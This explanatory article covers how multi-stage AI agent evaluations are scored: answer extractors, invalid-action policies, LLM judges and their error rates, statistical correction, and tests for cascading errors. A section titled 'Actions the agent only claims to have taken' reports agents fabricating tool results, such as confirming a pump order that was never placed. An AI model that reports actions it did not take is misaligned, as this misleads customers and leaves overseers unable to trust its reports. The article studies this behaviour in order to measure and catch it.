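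A strict answer extractor can also distort comparisons between conditions. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) examines how models perform when they read and write compressed language. Some models seemed more accurate when they wrote tersely, but the extractor also found more of their answers. On one set of science questions, it found an answer in only 49% of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary responses and in about 88% of its terse ones. Missing answers counted as wrong, so part of the apparent gain came from the extractor finding more answers. The paper therefore doesn't report such gains when the extractor found answers in fewer than 95% of the ordinary responses.

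A strict score is still useful to a company whose own software would reject the same bracket, but it understates how well the agent can choose the right part. Evaluators who save the raw messages can run both kinds of extractor over them and publish both scores. If the scores are far apart, the result depends heavily on the extractor. This comparison works fully only for a single message, because in a longer run a different reading would have changed what came after it.

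### How accurate are extractors?

Extractors do well when the agent chooses from a few fixed answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) manually checked a pattern-matching extractor on 100 outputs from each model and found it correct at least 98% of the time. The extractor was also counted as correct if it returned nothing when the model had refused to choose.

*LogicSkills* (2026) reports that a language model was 98% to 99% accurate at extracting answers from responses to logic problems. GPT-4o compared the extractions with the original responses and flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten others. The one clear error occurred when the extractor missed a change of answer partway through a response. Since a person saw only 15 cases, the estimate relies on GPT-4o having caught nearly all the errors.

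Extracting a full intention is much harder, as the clinical study shows. Models labelled four features of each passage, including the type of action, and matched the human labels on all four in only 18% to 35% of cases. Repair-desk messages are probably harder to interpret than a multiple-choice answer but easier than a clinical note.

Small error rates add up over a run. If an extractor reads 99% of messages correctly and its errors are independent, about 18% of runs with 20 messages will contain at least one misreading (1 − 0.99²⁰). An evaluator should therefore test an extractor on messages from the task and include many in which the agent hedges or changes its mind, since a random sample may contain few of them.

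### When the output is invalid

The evaluator also needs a rule for messages that don't yield a valid action. The simplest is to end the run. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of social games, gives an episode a score of zero if its actions are missing or invalid. In a long task, invalid messages can then affect scores more than anything else does. If each message independently has a 5% chance of being malformed, only 54% of 12-message runs will have no malformed messages.

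Asking the agent again recovers most of these runs. In *LLM-ODDR* (2025), where models assign taxi drivers to passengers, a reminder of the required format fixed 87% of the initial parsing failures. At that rate, one reminder per malformed message would get 92% of the 12-message runs past the parser. A format reminder reveals much less about the answer than telling the agent that its diagnosis is wrong, but a message that lists the valid parts may help it choose. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that lets agents correct a failed tool call and records first-attempt success separately from success after a repair.

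Another option is to make the agent lose a turn when its action is badly formatted. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) did nothing for that turn, and the run stopped after three invalid actions in a row. Losing a turn can decide the result if the agent has only ten, but hardly matters if it has 200.

Replacing an invalid action with a default keeps the run going, but it means the evaluator makes some of the agent's decisions. The simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a poker study, replaces an illegal action with a call, or with a fold if a call isn't allowed. Both are choices about risk, which is what the study measures. In one test in *Belief-State Engine* (2026), an agent has to work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and the default is to listen for another turn. Listening is cautious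 and often a good move, so an agent that produces invalid output can appear prudent. The researchers log how often the default is used, so readers can check for this.

Some evaluators exclude data when a model's output can't be turned into an action. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of coordination games, the program prompts the model once more and excludes the round if that also fails. It never guesses an action from keywords. Like dropping interrupted runs, this makes models look better if difficult rounds are excluded more often than easy ones.

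The best response to the unclear pump reply is a neutral request such as "Give one action." The agent can then order the pump or check the price of the valve, and the log records that it needed a second try. If the next reply is also unclear, the agent should lose a turn. A default order would be a bad idea because it could ship a part that nobody chose.

### Reporting invalid actions separately

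Readers need to know how often the policy was used, whatever it was. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, a different team from EnvSimBench's) is an early example of reporting this. It tested 27 models and sorted the end of each run into five categories: completed, invalid format, invalid action, out of turns (or stuck repeating itself) and out of space for the conversation. An invalid action follows the format but isn't one the environment allows. In the database tasks, 53.3% of runs ended with an invalid format, while in a simulated household 64.1% ended with an invalid action. The database tasks had a strict format check and no retries, so the 53.3% reflects the policy as well as the models, all of which are now obsolete.

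Invalid formats and unavailable actions need different fixes. In a later household test from *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), only 0.5% of a small model's turns had an invalid format, while 11.8% were correctly formatted but requested an action that wasn't available at that moment. A more forgiving parser would have helped this model very little, since few of its errors were in the format.

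*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) separates chess losses from failures to use the interface. A model loses the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid action, or takes ten turns without making a move. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without extended reasoning lost 71.9% of their games in this way, and reasoning models lost 24.4%. These failures don't fully explain the weaker models' poor results. Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-4o lost no games to such errors but won only 0% and 3.3% of them, respectively, and drew almost all the rest.

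Error categories have to separate the agent's errors from the evaluator's. In one part of *SMH-Bench* (2026), a smart-home test that required answers in JSON format, 22.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's classified errors were "LLM request or JSON parsing" errors, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.4. A failed request may be a network fault, while malformed JSON is usually caused by the model, and the combined figure doesn't show which occurred.

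### Actions the agent only claims to have taken

An agent can also report an action that never took place. Suppose it writes a request to order a pump and adds, in the same message, "Your pump is ordered and will arrive on Thursday." If the parser checks for a final answer first, the run ends before the order is placed, and the customer still receives the confirmation.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this pattern in tests of 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but reported a result as if it had. The fabrication rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed roughly 30% of the cases that a language-model judge identified. The experiment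 altered each agent's first tool call, but that can't explain the fabrications, since these agents had made no call to alter.

The software around the models explains much of this. The proprietary models called no tool in 469 runs, and in 462 of those they wrote an action and a final answer together. The parser gave priority to the final answer, and nothing made the model stop writing after the action. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with structured function calls. The prompt also didn't show which arguments each tool needed. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in ordinary runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

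The models still contributed to the problem, because they stated results they had not received. The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause. In a pilot with four OpenAI models, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could be chance. All 13 models in the main study are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but a parser with the same rule could still cut off a newer agent's action. Gurram suggests using structured function calls, forcing a stop after each action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the software hasn't executed.

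### Why the log is better evidence

A scorer that reads only the agent's answer can give credit for fabricated results. Gemini 2.0 Flash used no tool in 94% of the ordinary runs that could be checked. Simple text matching still scored it 63.4% correct, because its answers mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked the executed calls and their results, the score was 5.6%.

People can make the same mistake. Three annotators labelled 100 runs using only short task descriptions. The result of Gurram's check differed from their majority verdict on 18 runs. A review of the correct tool results supported the check in 16 of these and was inconclusive in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

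The environment's software writes the log of executed calls, so an agent can't add an order to it by claiming to have placed one. The log also records the exact part number and address, which the agent's summary may leave out. If the tools always give the same output for the same input, an evaluator can rerun the calls. Gurram did this for 10,396 logged results and reproduced all of them. The log should include both the call the agent wrote and the call the software executed, because any difference between them points to the extractor or the software as its source.

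An evaluator needs the log even when the final state looks right. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a test in which a customer asked to return two orders. The agent passed the customer to a human without using the return tool, and the benchmark counted this as a success because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. An evaluator reading the log would have seen that the agent never attempted a return. A logged call doesn't guarantee that the action worked, so the evaluator should also check the order table.

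The agent's own words are still needed for stage 2, where they may be the only record of the diagnosis.

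## How do language models judge whether a stage was passed?

A program can check the part ordered at stage 3 of the repair-desk task, but the diagnosis at stage 2 usually needs a judge. The agent might write, "the motor hums but no water moves, so I suspect the pump", and the judge must decide whether that counts as a correct diagnosis.

Changing the task can sometimes remove the need for a judge. If the agent has to pick a fault code from a list before it can order a part, a program can check stage 2 as easily as stage 3. But the list shows the agent the possible answers, so some agents will pass by guessing. An evaluator who wants an open-ended diagnosis needs a judge and has to find out how often the judge is wrong.

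### Rules for actions, a judge for understanding

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. It tests agents on reverse engineering, working out how a program behaves from its compiled form, without the source code. The agent must recover hidden text, called a flag, from each program. The researchers divide this work into eight stages and, in 15 runs, compare the verdict on each stage with a human expert's.

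| Stage | What the agent has to do | Grader | Matches with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Triage | Identify the file's format and protections | Rules | 15 of 15 |
| 2. Surface mapping | Use tools that expose the program's structure | Rules, sometimes the judge | 15 of 15 |
| 3. Control flow | Understand the branches that matter | Judge | 14 of 15 |
| 4a. Recognise the algorithm | Spot the main transformation of the data | Judge | 14 of 15 |
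| 4b. Name the algorithm | Say which known method it is | Judge | 13 of 15 |
| 5. Constraints | State what a valid input must satisfy | Judge | 12 of 15 |
| 6. Solver | Build something that works out the answer | Rules | 15 of 15 |
| 7. Flag | Produce the correct flag | Rules | 15 of 15 |

The rules run first, and for each stage they confirm, deny or abstain. A correct flag confirms the last stage. The rules deny surface mapping if the agent never ran a tool that exposes the program's structure, and abstain if it ran one but got uninformative results. They always abstain on the four stages that require understanding. The rules look for tool names only in commands the agent executed, so an agent gets no credit for writing "solve" in its plan.

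The judge grades only what the rules don't decide. It receives the agent's reasoning, the actual tool calls and their outputs, and a short description of the correct solution. The agent gets credit for a stage only if the judge cites a step in the run and quotes a few words from it. In the repair-desk example, the judge would have to quote the sentence that identifies the pump.

Software also hides the agent's result from the judge by removing the submitted flag, the true flag and any sign of whether the answer was right. Otherwise, the judge might credit the agent with understanding the program just because the flag was right. An agent can get the right flag without that understanding. Claude Opus 4.7 could produce about 7% of the flags in the easier of two challenge sets from the written descriptions, without seeing the programs.

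The judge's verdicts matched the expert's in 113 of 120 cases, or 94%. Sixty of the 120 cases come from the four stages graded mainly by rules, where there were no disagreements. For the four stages that require understanding, the judge and the expert agreed in 53 of 60 cases, or 88%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 94%.

In six of the seven disagreements, the judge withheld credit that the expert gave. The citation requirement may contribute, since it turns missing evidence into a fail. Four of the six came from a single run. In the other 14 runs, the judge agreed with the expert in 53 of 56 cases (95%), so one unusual run has a large effect on the result. The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 60 cases as independent. The expert, one of the paper's authors, was the only person labelling, so the study doesn't show how often two experts would disagree.

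A strict judge can affect what researchers conclude. Benkraouda and colleagues find that agents mostly fall short on the stages that require understanding, but their judge also tends to withhold credit on those stages. Their comparison between solved and unsolved runs is more reliable because the same judge graded both.

### Segments and checklists

A long run may contain more material than a judge can read reliably at once. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on smartphone tasks that average 26 steps. It divides each run into segments of about 10 steps and gives the screenshots to GPT-4o, which decides whether the agent has reached a milestone and, if so, at which step.

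Some milestones have to come in order, such as checking a schedule and then telling someone about it. The judge checks one segment after another for the first milestone, and once it finds it, looks for the next one starting from the following step. Other milestones can come in any order, such as filtering products by price and by brand. The judge receives all the milestones in such a group together and identifies which ones appear in the segment. At the repair desk, the diagnosis has to come before placing the order, but placing the order and making the booking could form an unordered group.

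In the ordered method, a judge that overlooks a milestone keeps searching for it until the run ends and never looks for the later ones. The agent then loses credit for everything after the missed milestone, even though nothing stopped its run. If the judge places a milestone at too late a step, the next search may begin after the evidence it needs. Cao and colleagues argue that short segments make the judge more reliable, but their main results don't include a comparison with human labels.

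Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, use a checklist. They write each subgoal as a plain sentence called a grading note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 reads the log of the run and judges one note at a time. It judges each note several times, and the majority verdict counts. They instruct it not to accept an imagined tool call in place of a real one.

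Grading notes are easy to write and can be used for many kinds of task. But the judge is given only the log, so it can't check whether a database really changed. Chong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

To test the judge, people labelled eight samples of 27 to 42 subgoals each. The researchers measured the judge's agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. The two lowest, 0.60 and 0.71, were for runs in which GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the judge. The judge may be worse at grading its own model's work, but the samples are too small to tell.

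Kappa also depends on the share of subgoals that pass. If a judge and a person each pass 90% of them, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so even 93% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.6. The reported values are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted every subgoal that a person labelled "ambiguous" as agreement.

### Judges that inspect or enter the environment

Giving the judge access to the environment should help it notice when a logged order never reached the order table. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* with 516 labelled runs of tasks involving web searches, files and databases, and office software. For the search tasks, the judge could look things up on the web. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could inspect with tools.

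The F1 score measures a judge's accuracy by combining the share of its passes that are correct with the share of true passes that it finds. With access to tools, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on tasks with a Postgres database. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, did about as well without tools, scoring 75.1 from the logs alone.

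F1 scores can make a judge look better than it is. If half the runs in a sample are successes, a judge that passes every run scores 67. Some of the judges without tools scored lower than that.

These verdicts also cover whole runs or final answers rather than stages. The final state may not show which steps the agent took. Suppose an agent orders a hose, cancels it and orders a pump. A judge that checks only current orders would find one pump and might record that the agent ordered the right part the first time. Grading each stage requires either a copy of the environment saved at that stage or a log of the changes. The judge should also have read-only access, since one that can place orders might alter the state it is grading.

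In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the judge plays one member of a family of five in a life-simulation game. It tests the other members against 32 criteria, for example by asking a character to fetch a coffee and watching whether the character does so. The possible verdicts are pass, fail and insufficient evidence.

Two other judges could only read records of ordinary sessions. They reached a pass or fail verdict on 56% and 54% of the criteria, often because the situation they needed to see had never come up. The judge inside the game could create those situations, and reached a verdict on 92%. It matched human labels 70% of the time, compared with 33% and 40% for the other two. Insufficient evidence counted as a mismatch, so part of this difference is due to missing situations rather than poor judgement.

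The active judge recognised 93 of the 114 cases that people labelled as passes (82%), but only 87 of the 144 they labelled as fails (60%). It didn't wrongly pass all of the other 57 fails, because in some of them it found insufficient evidence.

A judge of this kind could play the customer at the repair desk and mention a symptom that contradicts the agent's diagnosis, to see whether the agent reconsiders. Evaluators would have to exclude these runs from the end-to-end success rate, because the judge influenced them. The judge may also give away the answer, so Ryu and colleagues reject any probe that hints at the desired response or has the judge carry out the behaviour itself.

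### Rules need checking too

A program applies its rule the same way every time, but the rule may be wrong. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) grades agents in the video game Minecraft entirely with rules. One kind of rule checks whether the agent holds a required number of some item, and another checks whether it has entered a particular area. A group of language-model agents wrote the tasks, built the scenes and set the rules.

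People then reviewed 1,039 of these tasks, watching a run of each, and rejected 226 (22%). The rejection rate rose from 11% for tasks with one step to 34% for tasks with four. Reviewers rejected a task if its steps didn't fit together properly, if its quality score was below 4 out of 5, or if a rule didn't match the subgoal it was meant to check, so the 22% includes tasks rejected for reasons other than faulty rules. Ju and colleagues report that their rule-based grader was reliable when compared with human evaluation, but the benchmark uses only the tasks that passed the review.

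An area rule can pass an agent that wanders through by accident. At the repair desk, a rule that accepts only one part number would fail every agent that orders a compatible replacement with a newer number. Shi and colleagues checked their office-task labels by hand because the original scripts, which compared each result with a reference file, could miss details and unusual cases.

### What a wrong verdict does to a run

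A false fail is a verdict of "fail" on a stage that the agent passed, and a false pass is a verdict of "pass" on a stage that it failed. A false fail does the most harm when it comes during the run and ends it. If the judge grades the run afterwards, a false fail on one stage usually doesn't affect the evidence about the other stages.

As calculated earlier, a grader that wrongly fails 5% of correct stages would stop about 19% of perfect four-stage runs. With eight stages, and errors that are again independent, the share rises to

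1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

At the repair desk, 27% of runs would finish with perfect grading. With the same error rate at each of the four stages, the figure falls to

0.27 × 0.95⁴ = 22%

These calculations change if the errors cluster. If all the false fails fell in the same 5% of runs, the judge would stop only 5% of perfect runs instead of 34%. In the study by Benkraouda and colleagues, the judge's six false fails fell in three of the 15 runs, with four in a single run. The judge graded the runs after they had finished, but if it had graded them live, it could have wrongly ended those three.

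Under some scores, one wrong verdict can erase credit for later stages even when the judging happens after the run. Reveree reports both the share of stages that an agent reached and the share it reached in an unbroken sequence from the first stage. If an agent passes all eight stages and the judge wrongly fails the third, the first score falls from 8/8 to 7/8 and the second falls to 2/8. An evaluator can limit the effect of such an error by reporting both scores.

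A false pass distorts the results in another way, because it sends bad work on to the next stage. In 18 of the 90 repair-desk runs where the agent finds the right record, it then makes a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the judge passes six of these diagnoses and the agent orders the wrong part each time.

| | Correct verdicts | Six false passes at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass stage 2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 78 of 90 (87%) |
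| Pass stage 3 | 36 of 72 (50%) | 36 of 78 (46%) |
| Finish the task | 27 of 100 | 27 of 100 |

The agent now looks better at diagnosis and worse at ordering than it is, so a developer might try to improve how it reads the parts catalogue when the real problem is the diagnosis. Whether an order that fits a wrong diagnosis deserves some credit is a separate scoring question. The completion rate stays the same because the check at stage 3 catches all six wrong parts. No later stage would catch a false pass at stage 4, so if the judge passed three of the nine failed bookings, the completion rate would rise from 27% to 30%.

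If a judge wrongly passes a stage during the run, a later check can catch the mistake, but wrongly failing the stage stops the run and removes the chance of a later check. When a judge has to decide during the run, it therefore makes sense to let the agent continue in doubtful cases and grade them more carefully afterwards.

### Reducing the number of errors

The simplest remedy is to repeat the judgement. If each verdict on a correct stage has an independent 5% chance of being a fail, the majority of three verdicts is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and eight live gates stop about 6% of perfect runs instead of 34%. But the same model may make the same mistake each time. If the judge fails 4% of correct stages on every attempt, and only the remaining percentage point of its error rate is random, majority voting still stops 28% of perfect runs.

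Results from Chong and colleagues suggest that voting over one judge's repeated verdicts often changes little. In an airline task they examined closely, the verdicts varied noticeably in only two of 20 runs, though this consistency doesn't show that they were correct. A vote between different models may help more, since they are less likely to share the same errors. Shi and colleagues used a vote of six models to label part of their search data, so the reference answers for those runs came from other models.

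Evaluators can also let the judge abstain when the evidence is unclear, and allow the run to continue. Abstentions need their own category in the results. Suppose the judge passes 60 of the 90 diagnoses, fails 12 and abstains on 18. If the other 72 verdicts are correct, the true success rate is between 67% and 87%. Leaving out the abstentions would give 83%, which could make the agent look better than it is, just as leaving out runs that never reach a stage could.

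A person could review every verdict that would end a run. At the repair desk, 73 of 100 runs contain a real failure, and a judge with a 5% false-fail rate would also wrongly fail about 11 correct stages. If the judge catches every real failure, the reviewer would see about 84 of 298 verdicts. Each run has to pause until the reviewer answers, or the evaluator has to save its state and resume it later. Review removes false fails but leaves false passes, which the reviewer never sees, so any remaining errors raise the score. Reviewing a random sample of passes would show how much they raise it.

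Saving the full log and a copy of the environment after each stage lets the evaluator regrade the runs later with a better judge, or have two judges grade exactly the same work. The evaluator should regrade every run, because regrading only the failures can raise the score but never lower it. If a judge's verdict stopped an agent during the run, regrading can't show what it would have done afterward.

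### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Even if the judge makes mistakes, an evaluator can estimate the true success rate by having a person label a random sample of the work. Let

- p be the true share of attempts that pass the stage
- q be the share that the judge passes
- f be the false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge passes
- m be the false-fail rate, the share of successful attempts that the judge fails

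The judge's passes consist of the true passes that it recognises and the failures that it wrongly passes:

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge passes 82.7% of the 90 diagnoses, wrongly passes a third of the bad ones and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. The corrected rate is

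(0.827 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333 − 0.05) = 80%

which is the true rate at stage 2.

To correct for a judge's errors, the evaluator has to know how often the judge passes failed stages and how often it fails successful ones. An overall agreement figure, such as the 88% for Reveree's judge, isn't enough to calculate these rates, because they also depend on how many of the errors were false passes and how many successes and failures the sample contained.

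The error rates are estimates, and small samples make them very uncertain. If a person labels 60 diagnoses and 12 are wrong, the false-pass rate is estimated from those 12 cases. If the judge passed four of them, the 95% interval for that rate is 14% to 61%. Putting the two ends of that interval into the formula, with everything else unchanged, gives success rates of 85% and 64%, respectively.

The correction also magnifies chance variation in the judge's pass rate. The active judge in the family simulation missed 18% of the passes, and its false-pass rate was at most 40%. If that rate was 40%, the formula's denominator is 0.42, so each percentage point of error in q becomes about 2.4 points in the corrected rate. As f + m approaches 1, the judge's verdicts carry almost no information, and the corrected rate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

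An alternative is to check the judge's passes and fails separately. Let a be the share of its passes that a person confirms and b the share of its fails that a person overturns. Then

p = qa + (1 − q)b

In the same example, a person would confirm about 92% of the judge's passes and overturn about 23% of its fails, which again gives 80%. This formula doesn't divide by a small number, so its results stay between 0% and 100%. But a and b depend on the agent's success rate as well as on the judge, so an evaluator can't reuse them for a much better or worse agent. An evaluator can reuse the error rates in the first formula for another agent, but only if the judge is equally accurate on that agent's work.

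Both corrections assume that the human labels are right and that the labelled sample is representative. A single correction for all stages and agents could therefore mislead. Benkraouda and colleagues found 93% agreement on control flow but 80% on constraints, and Chong and colleagues found that agreement varied between agents. Those samples are too small to establish real differences, but the variation is a reason to estimate the judge's errors separately for each stage and agent. Labelling whole runs is a safer way to estimate the end-to-end success rate than multiplying corrected stage rates, because the judge's errors at different stages may be related.

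Neither formula can recover the results of runs that a live judge stopped. If the repair-desk completion rate has fallen to 22%, dividing by 0.95⁴ gives 27%, but that figure is right only if the wrongly stopped runs would have done as well as the others. If the judge tends to fail correct diagnoses that are worded unusually, and agents use such wording mostly for difficult faults, the wrongly stopped runs would have finished less often than the rest, and the corrected figure will be too high.

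## Do early mistakes cause the later failures?

Suppose an agent at the repair desk names the wrong fault and then orders the wrong part. The order follows from the diagnosis, so this is a cascading error, a later failure caused by an earlier mistake. The agent then books the visit for the wrong address. The address comes from the customer's record, so the wrong diagnosis probably didn't cause this failure. The wrong diagnosis and the wrong address may instead have a common cause, such as a confusing message from the customer, an agent that is weak at both stages, or a conversation so long that the agent lost track of details.

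A developer who improves an agent's diagnoses will also improve its orders if wrong diagnoses cause wrong orders. But if a confusing message causes both the wrong diagnosis and the wrong address, better diagnosis won't fix the address.

### How a common cause can look like a cascade

In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard cases, the agent passes 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones at stage 1, and 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones at stage 2. Suppose now that every run continues to stage 2, and that stage 2 does not use the result of stage 1.

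| Result of stage 1 | Runs | Pass stage 2 | Success rate at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 50 (45 easy, 5 hard) | 37 | 74% |
| Failed | 50 (5 easy, 45 hard) | 13 | 26% |

Neither stage affects the other, but an evaluator could easily mistake these results for a cascade. Correcting stage 1 in all 50 failed runs would still leave 13 of them passing stage 2.

A mistake caused a later failure if the failure would not have happened in the same run without the mistake. Logs record only what did happen, so evaluators use three kinds of evidence to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

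| Evidence | What the evaluator does | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-by-stage patterns | Counts failures in ordinary runs | Which failures occur together, and in what order |
| Planted errors | Adds a known mistake and compares the run with one that lacks it | The average effect of that kind of mistake |
| Corrected replays | Fixes one of the agent's own mistakes and repeats the rest of the run | Whether that mistake mattered in that run |

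### Accuracy by stage

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) tested agents on simulated investigations, such as finding the faults on a circuit board. In the longest tasks, called campaigns, an agent studies one hidden system over three, five or at least eight stages. It ends each stage by submitting a final answer, which a program checks against the truth. A wrong answer doesn't end the campaign. All the stages share one budget of experiments, which is too small to solve each stage from scratch, so the agent has to reuse what it has learned.

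Among campaigns that reached the final answer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got the first stage right 81% to 85% of the time, regardless of campaign length. Its accuracy fell to 55% at the third stage of the three-stage campaigns, 49% at the fifth stage of the five-stage campaigns, and 38% at the eighth stage of the longest campaigns.

Of the 310 five-stage campaigns that reached the final answer, 107 were correct at every stage. Of the rest, 103 first went wrong at stage 1 or 2, 54 at stage 3 or 4, and 46 at the last stage. Lorup concludes that errors mostly start early and carry forward.

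The counts of first errors don't show whether early mistakes cause later failures, because they leave out everything after the first error. They would look much the same if errors didn't carry forward. If the agent had a constant 81% chance of passing each stage, about 107 of the 310 campaigns would first go wrong at stage 1 or 2, close to the actual 103.

A better test is to compare the last stage in campaigns with and without an earlier error. The first four stages were right in 153 campaigns (107 + 46), and the agent passed the last stage in 107 of these, or 70%. The published pass rate of 49% for the last stage implies that the agent passed it in about 45 of the other 157 campaigns, or 29%. The agent therefore passed the last stage much less often in campaigns with an earlier error. A cascade would produce such a gap, but the invented table has a similar gap without a cascade.

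Early mistakes and later failures could plausibly have a common cause, such as the kind of problem. The campaigns cover very different kinds of problem, and Flash completed 96% of the five-stage campaigns about contaminated samples but none of those about circuit faults. Comparing campaigns about the same kind of problem would remove some of this effect.

A limit on reasoning may also cause both the early mistakes and the later failures. Flash could use at most 16,384 tokens per call, and it hit that limit in 27% of its decisions on the harder levels. Lorup notes that a cut-off turn can spoil any stage. In a smaller comparison of 42 campaigns, Flash completed 28 with more reasoning effort and a much higher limit, and 13 at the usual settings.

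Lorup says that later stages are "not harder in isolation" and attributes the fall in accuracy to their dependence on earlier truths, on the agent's records and sometimes on its own earlier answers. This argument is based on how the campaigns are built. A scripted program that tracks every explanation consistent with the evidence completes 92% to 94% of campaigns at each length, so the late stages are solvable with good records. But a language model might still find the eighth stage harder than the first, even with correct records. Starting the model at stage 8 from a prepared state would test this directly.

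Some late failures may also begin in a stage that the agent passed. An agent can answer stage 2 correctly but fail stage 8 because it forgot to write down a measurement, and a list of passed and failed stages would show no early mistake. In the longest campaigns, older measurements disappear from the agent's view, but it can save them in a notebook. Flash's success on the contaminated-sample campaigns fell from 96% with five stages to 6% with eight. Lorup also examined 123 failures by a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly in even longer campaigns. The agent had let measurements disappear without noting them, or had noted them without the numbers.

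Errors don't always grow as work passes along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three language models answer the same question in turn, each seeing all the earlier answers. They ran 500 chains and scored unsupported or false claims from 0 to 1. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly too, from 0.789 to 0.769.

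These averages don't show what the earlier errors caused. The later models may have corrected false claims, or they may have written more cautious answers that happened to contain fewer false claims. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains with planted false claims, which are better suited to testing what an early error causes.

### Planting an error in the first tool call

Gurram, whose study of fabricated tool results was described earlier, also ran an experiment with planted errors. After an agent wrote its first tool call, the software changed one argument before executing it. The new value was wrong but valid, such as Manchester instead of London, another patient's number or a date shifted by 180 days. The agent then received the result of the altered call and carried on. It couldn't reject the change, but it could notice that the result didn't match its request and repeat the call.

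Gurram paired each altered run with an ordinary run by the same model on the same task. A hard task or a weak model affects both runs in a pair, so neither can explain a difference between the two runs. The experiment had 1,085 pairs from seven models, with 175 from each of six models and 35 from o3-mini.

The success rate fell from 47.6% in the ordinary runs to 25.5% in the altered ones, a drop of 22 percentage points with a 95% interval of 18 to 26. Of the 516 tasks that agents completed in the ordinary run, they failed 286 in the altered run. In 47 pairs, agents failed the ordinary run but completed the altered one, presumably by chance.

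In 376 pairs, the altered run executed at least one tool call and had no calls rejected as invalid. Success in these pairs fell from 74% to 29%. This drop is closer to the effect of an error that reaches the tools, but Gurram treats it as descriptive because the pairs were selected based on what happened after the change.

In 157 of the 286 new failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In 135 of those 157, its answer also contained claims that the correct data didn't support. The other 22 failed only because Gurram's check counts the altered call itself as a mistake, so they aren't evidence of a later failure.

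Gurram describes recovery as rare but doesn't report how often agents noticed the error. Of the 376 pairs, the ordinary run succeeded in 277, and the altered run also succeeded in 91 of those. A run passes the check only if every necessary call has the right arguments, so in those 91 altered runs, either the agent made the correct call at some point or the task didn't require the altered call. "Rare" may therefore be too strong for runs in which the tools worked normally.

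The planted error raised the failure rate by only 0.6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.9 points for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 25 to 36 points for the other five models. But Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and many of GPT-4o-mini's calls were invalid. A wrong argument has no effect if the call never runs, so an evaluator should check that the planted error took effect before calling an agent robust.

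The choice of grader can also hide a cascade. When three language models judged the same pairs by majority vote, the measured effect shrank from 22 points to 2.5. The models compared each answer with a description of the task and failed about two-thirds of the answers in both conditions, which left little room for a drop. Under simple text matching, scores were slightly higher with the planted errors, because an answer about the wrong city could still contain the expected words.

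An earlier version of the study reported that errors propagated with a probability of about 0.62. Gurram withdrew that figure after finding that the propagation score depended partly on whether the final answer was wrong. Such a score will indicate propagation even if the planted error had no effect.

The experiment shows that one wrong argument can cause later failures, but all seven models are old, so the size of the effect may differ for current agents. Planted errors also differ from natural ones. An agent that asked about London has a reason to question a result for Manchester, but it would see nothing odd in that result if it had misread the request and asked about Manchester itself.

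An error in the conversation might also make a model less accurate at later stages that don't use the wrong result. To test this at the repair desk, an evaluator could plant a wrong diagnosis and measure the success rate at booking, which doesn't depend on the diagnosis. The comparison runs would need equally long conversations with the right diagnosis, because length alone may affect accuracy. Teacher forcing doesn't isolate this effect, because the correct replies it supplies can also change the model's style.

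### First, unrecovered and decisive errors

When a run contains several mistakes, "the error that caused the failure" can mean different things. The first error is the earliest mistake of any kind. The first unrecovered error is the earliest one the agent never corrected. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In this repair-desk run, these are three different mistakes.

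| What the agent does | Type of error |
|---|---|
| Opens the wrong customer's record, notices and switches to the right one | First error |
| Writes down the wrong age for the dishwasher and never corrects it | First unrecovered error |
| Diagnoses a blocked hose when the pump has seized | Decisive error |
| Orders a hose | Consequence of the diagnosis |
| Books a visit to the right address | None |

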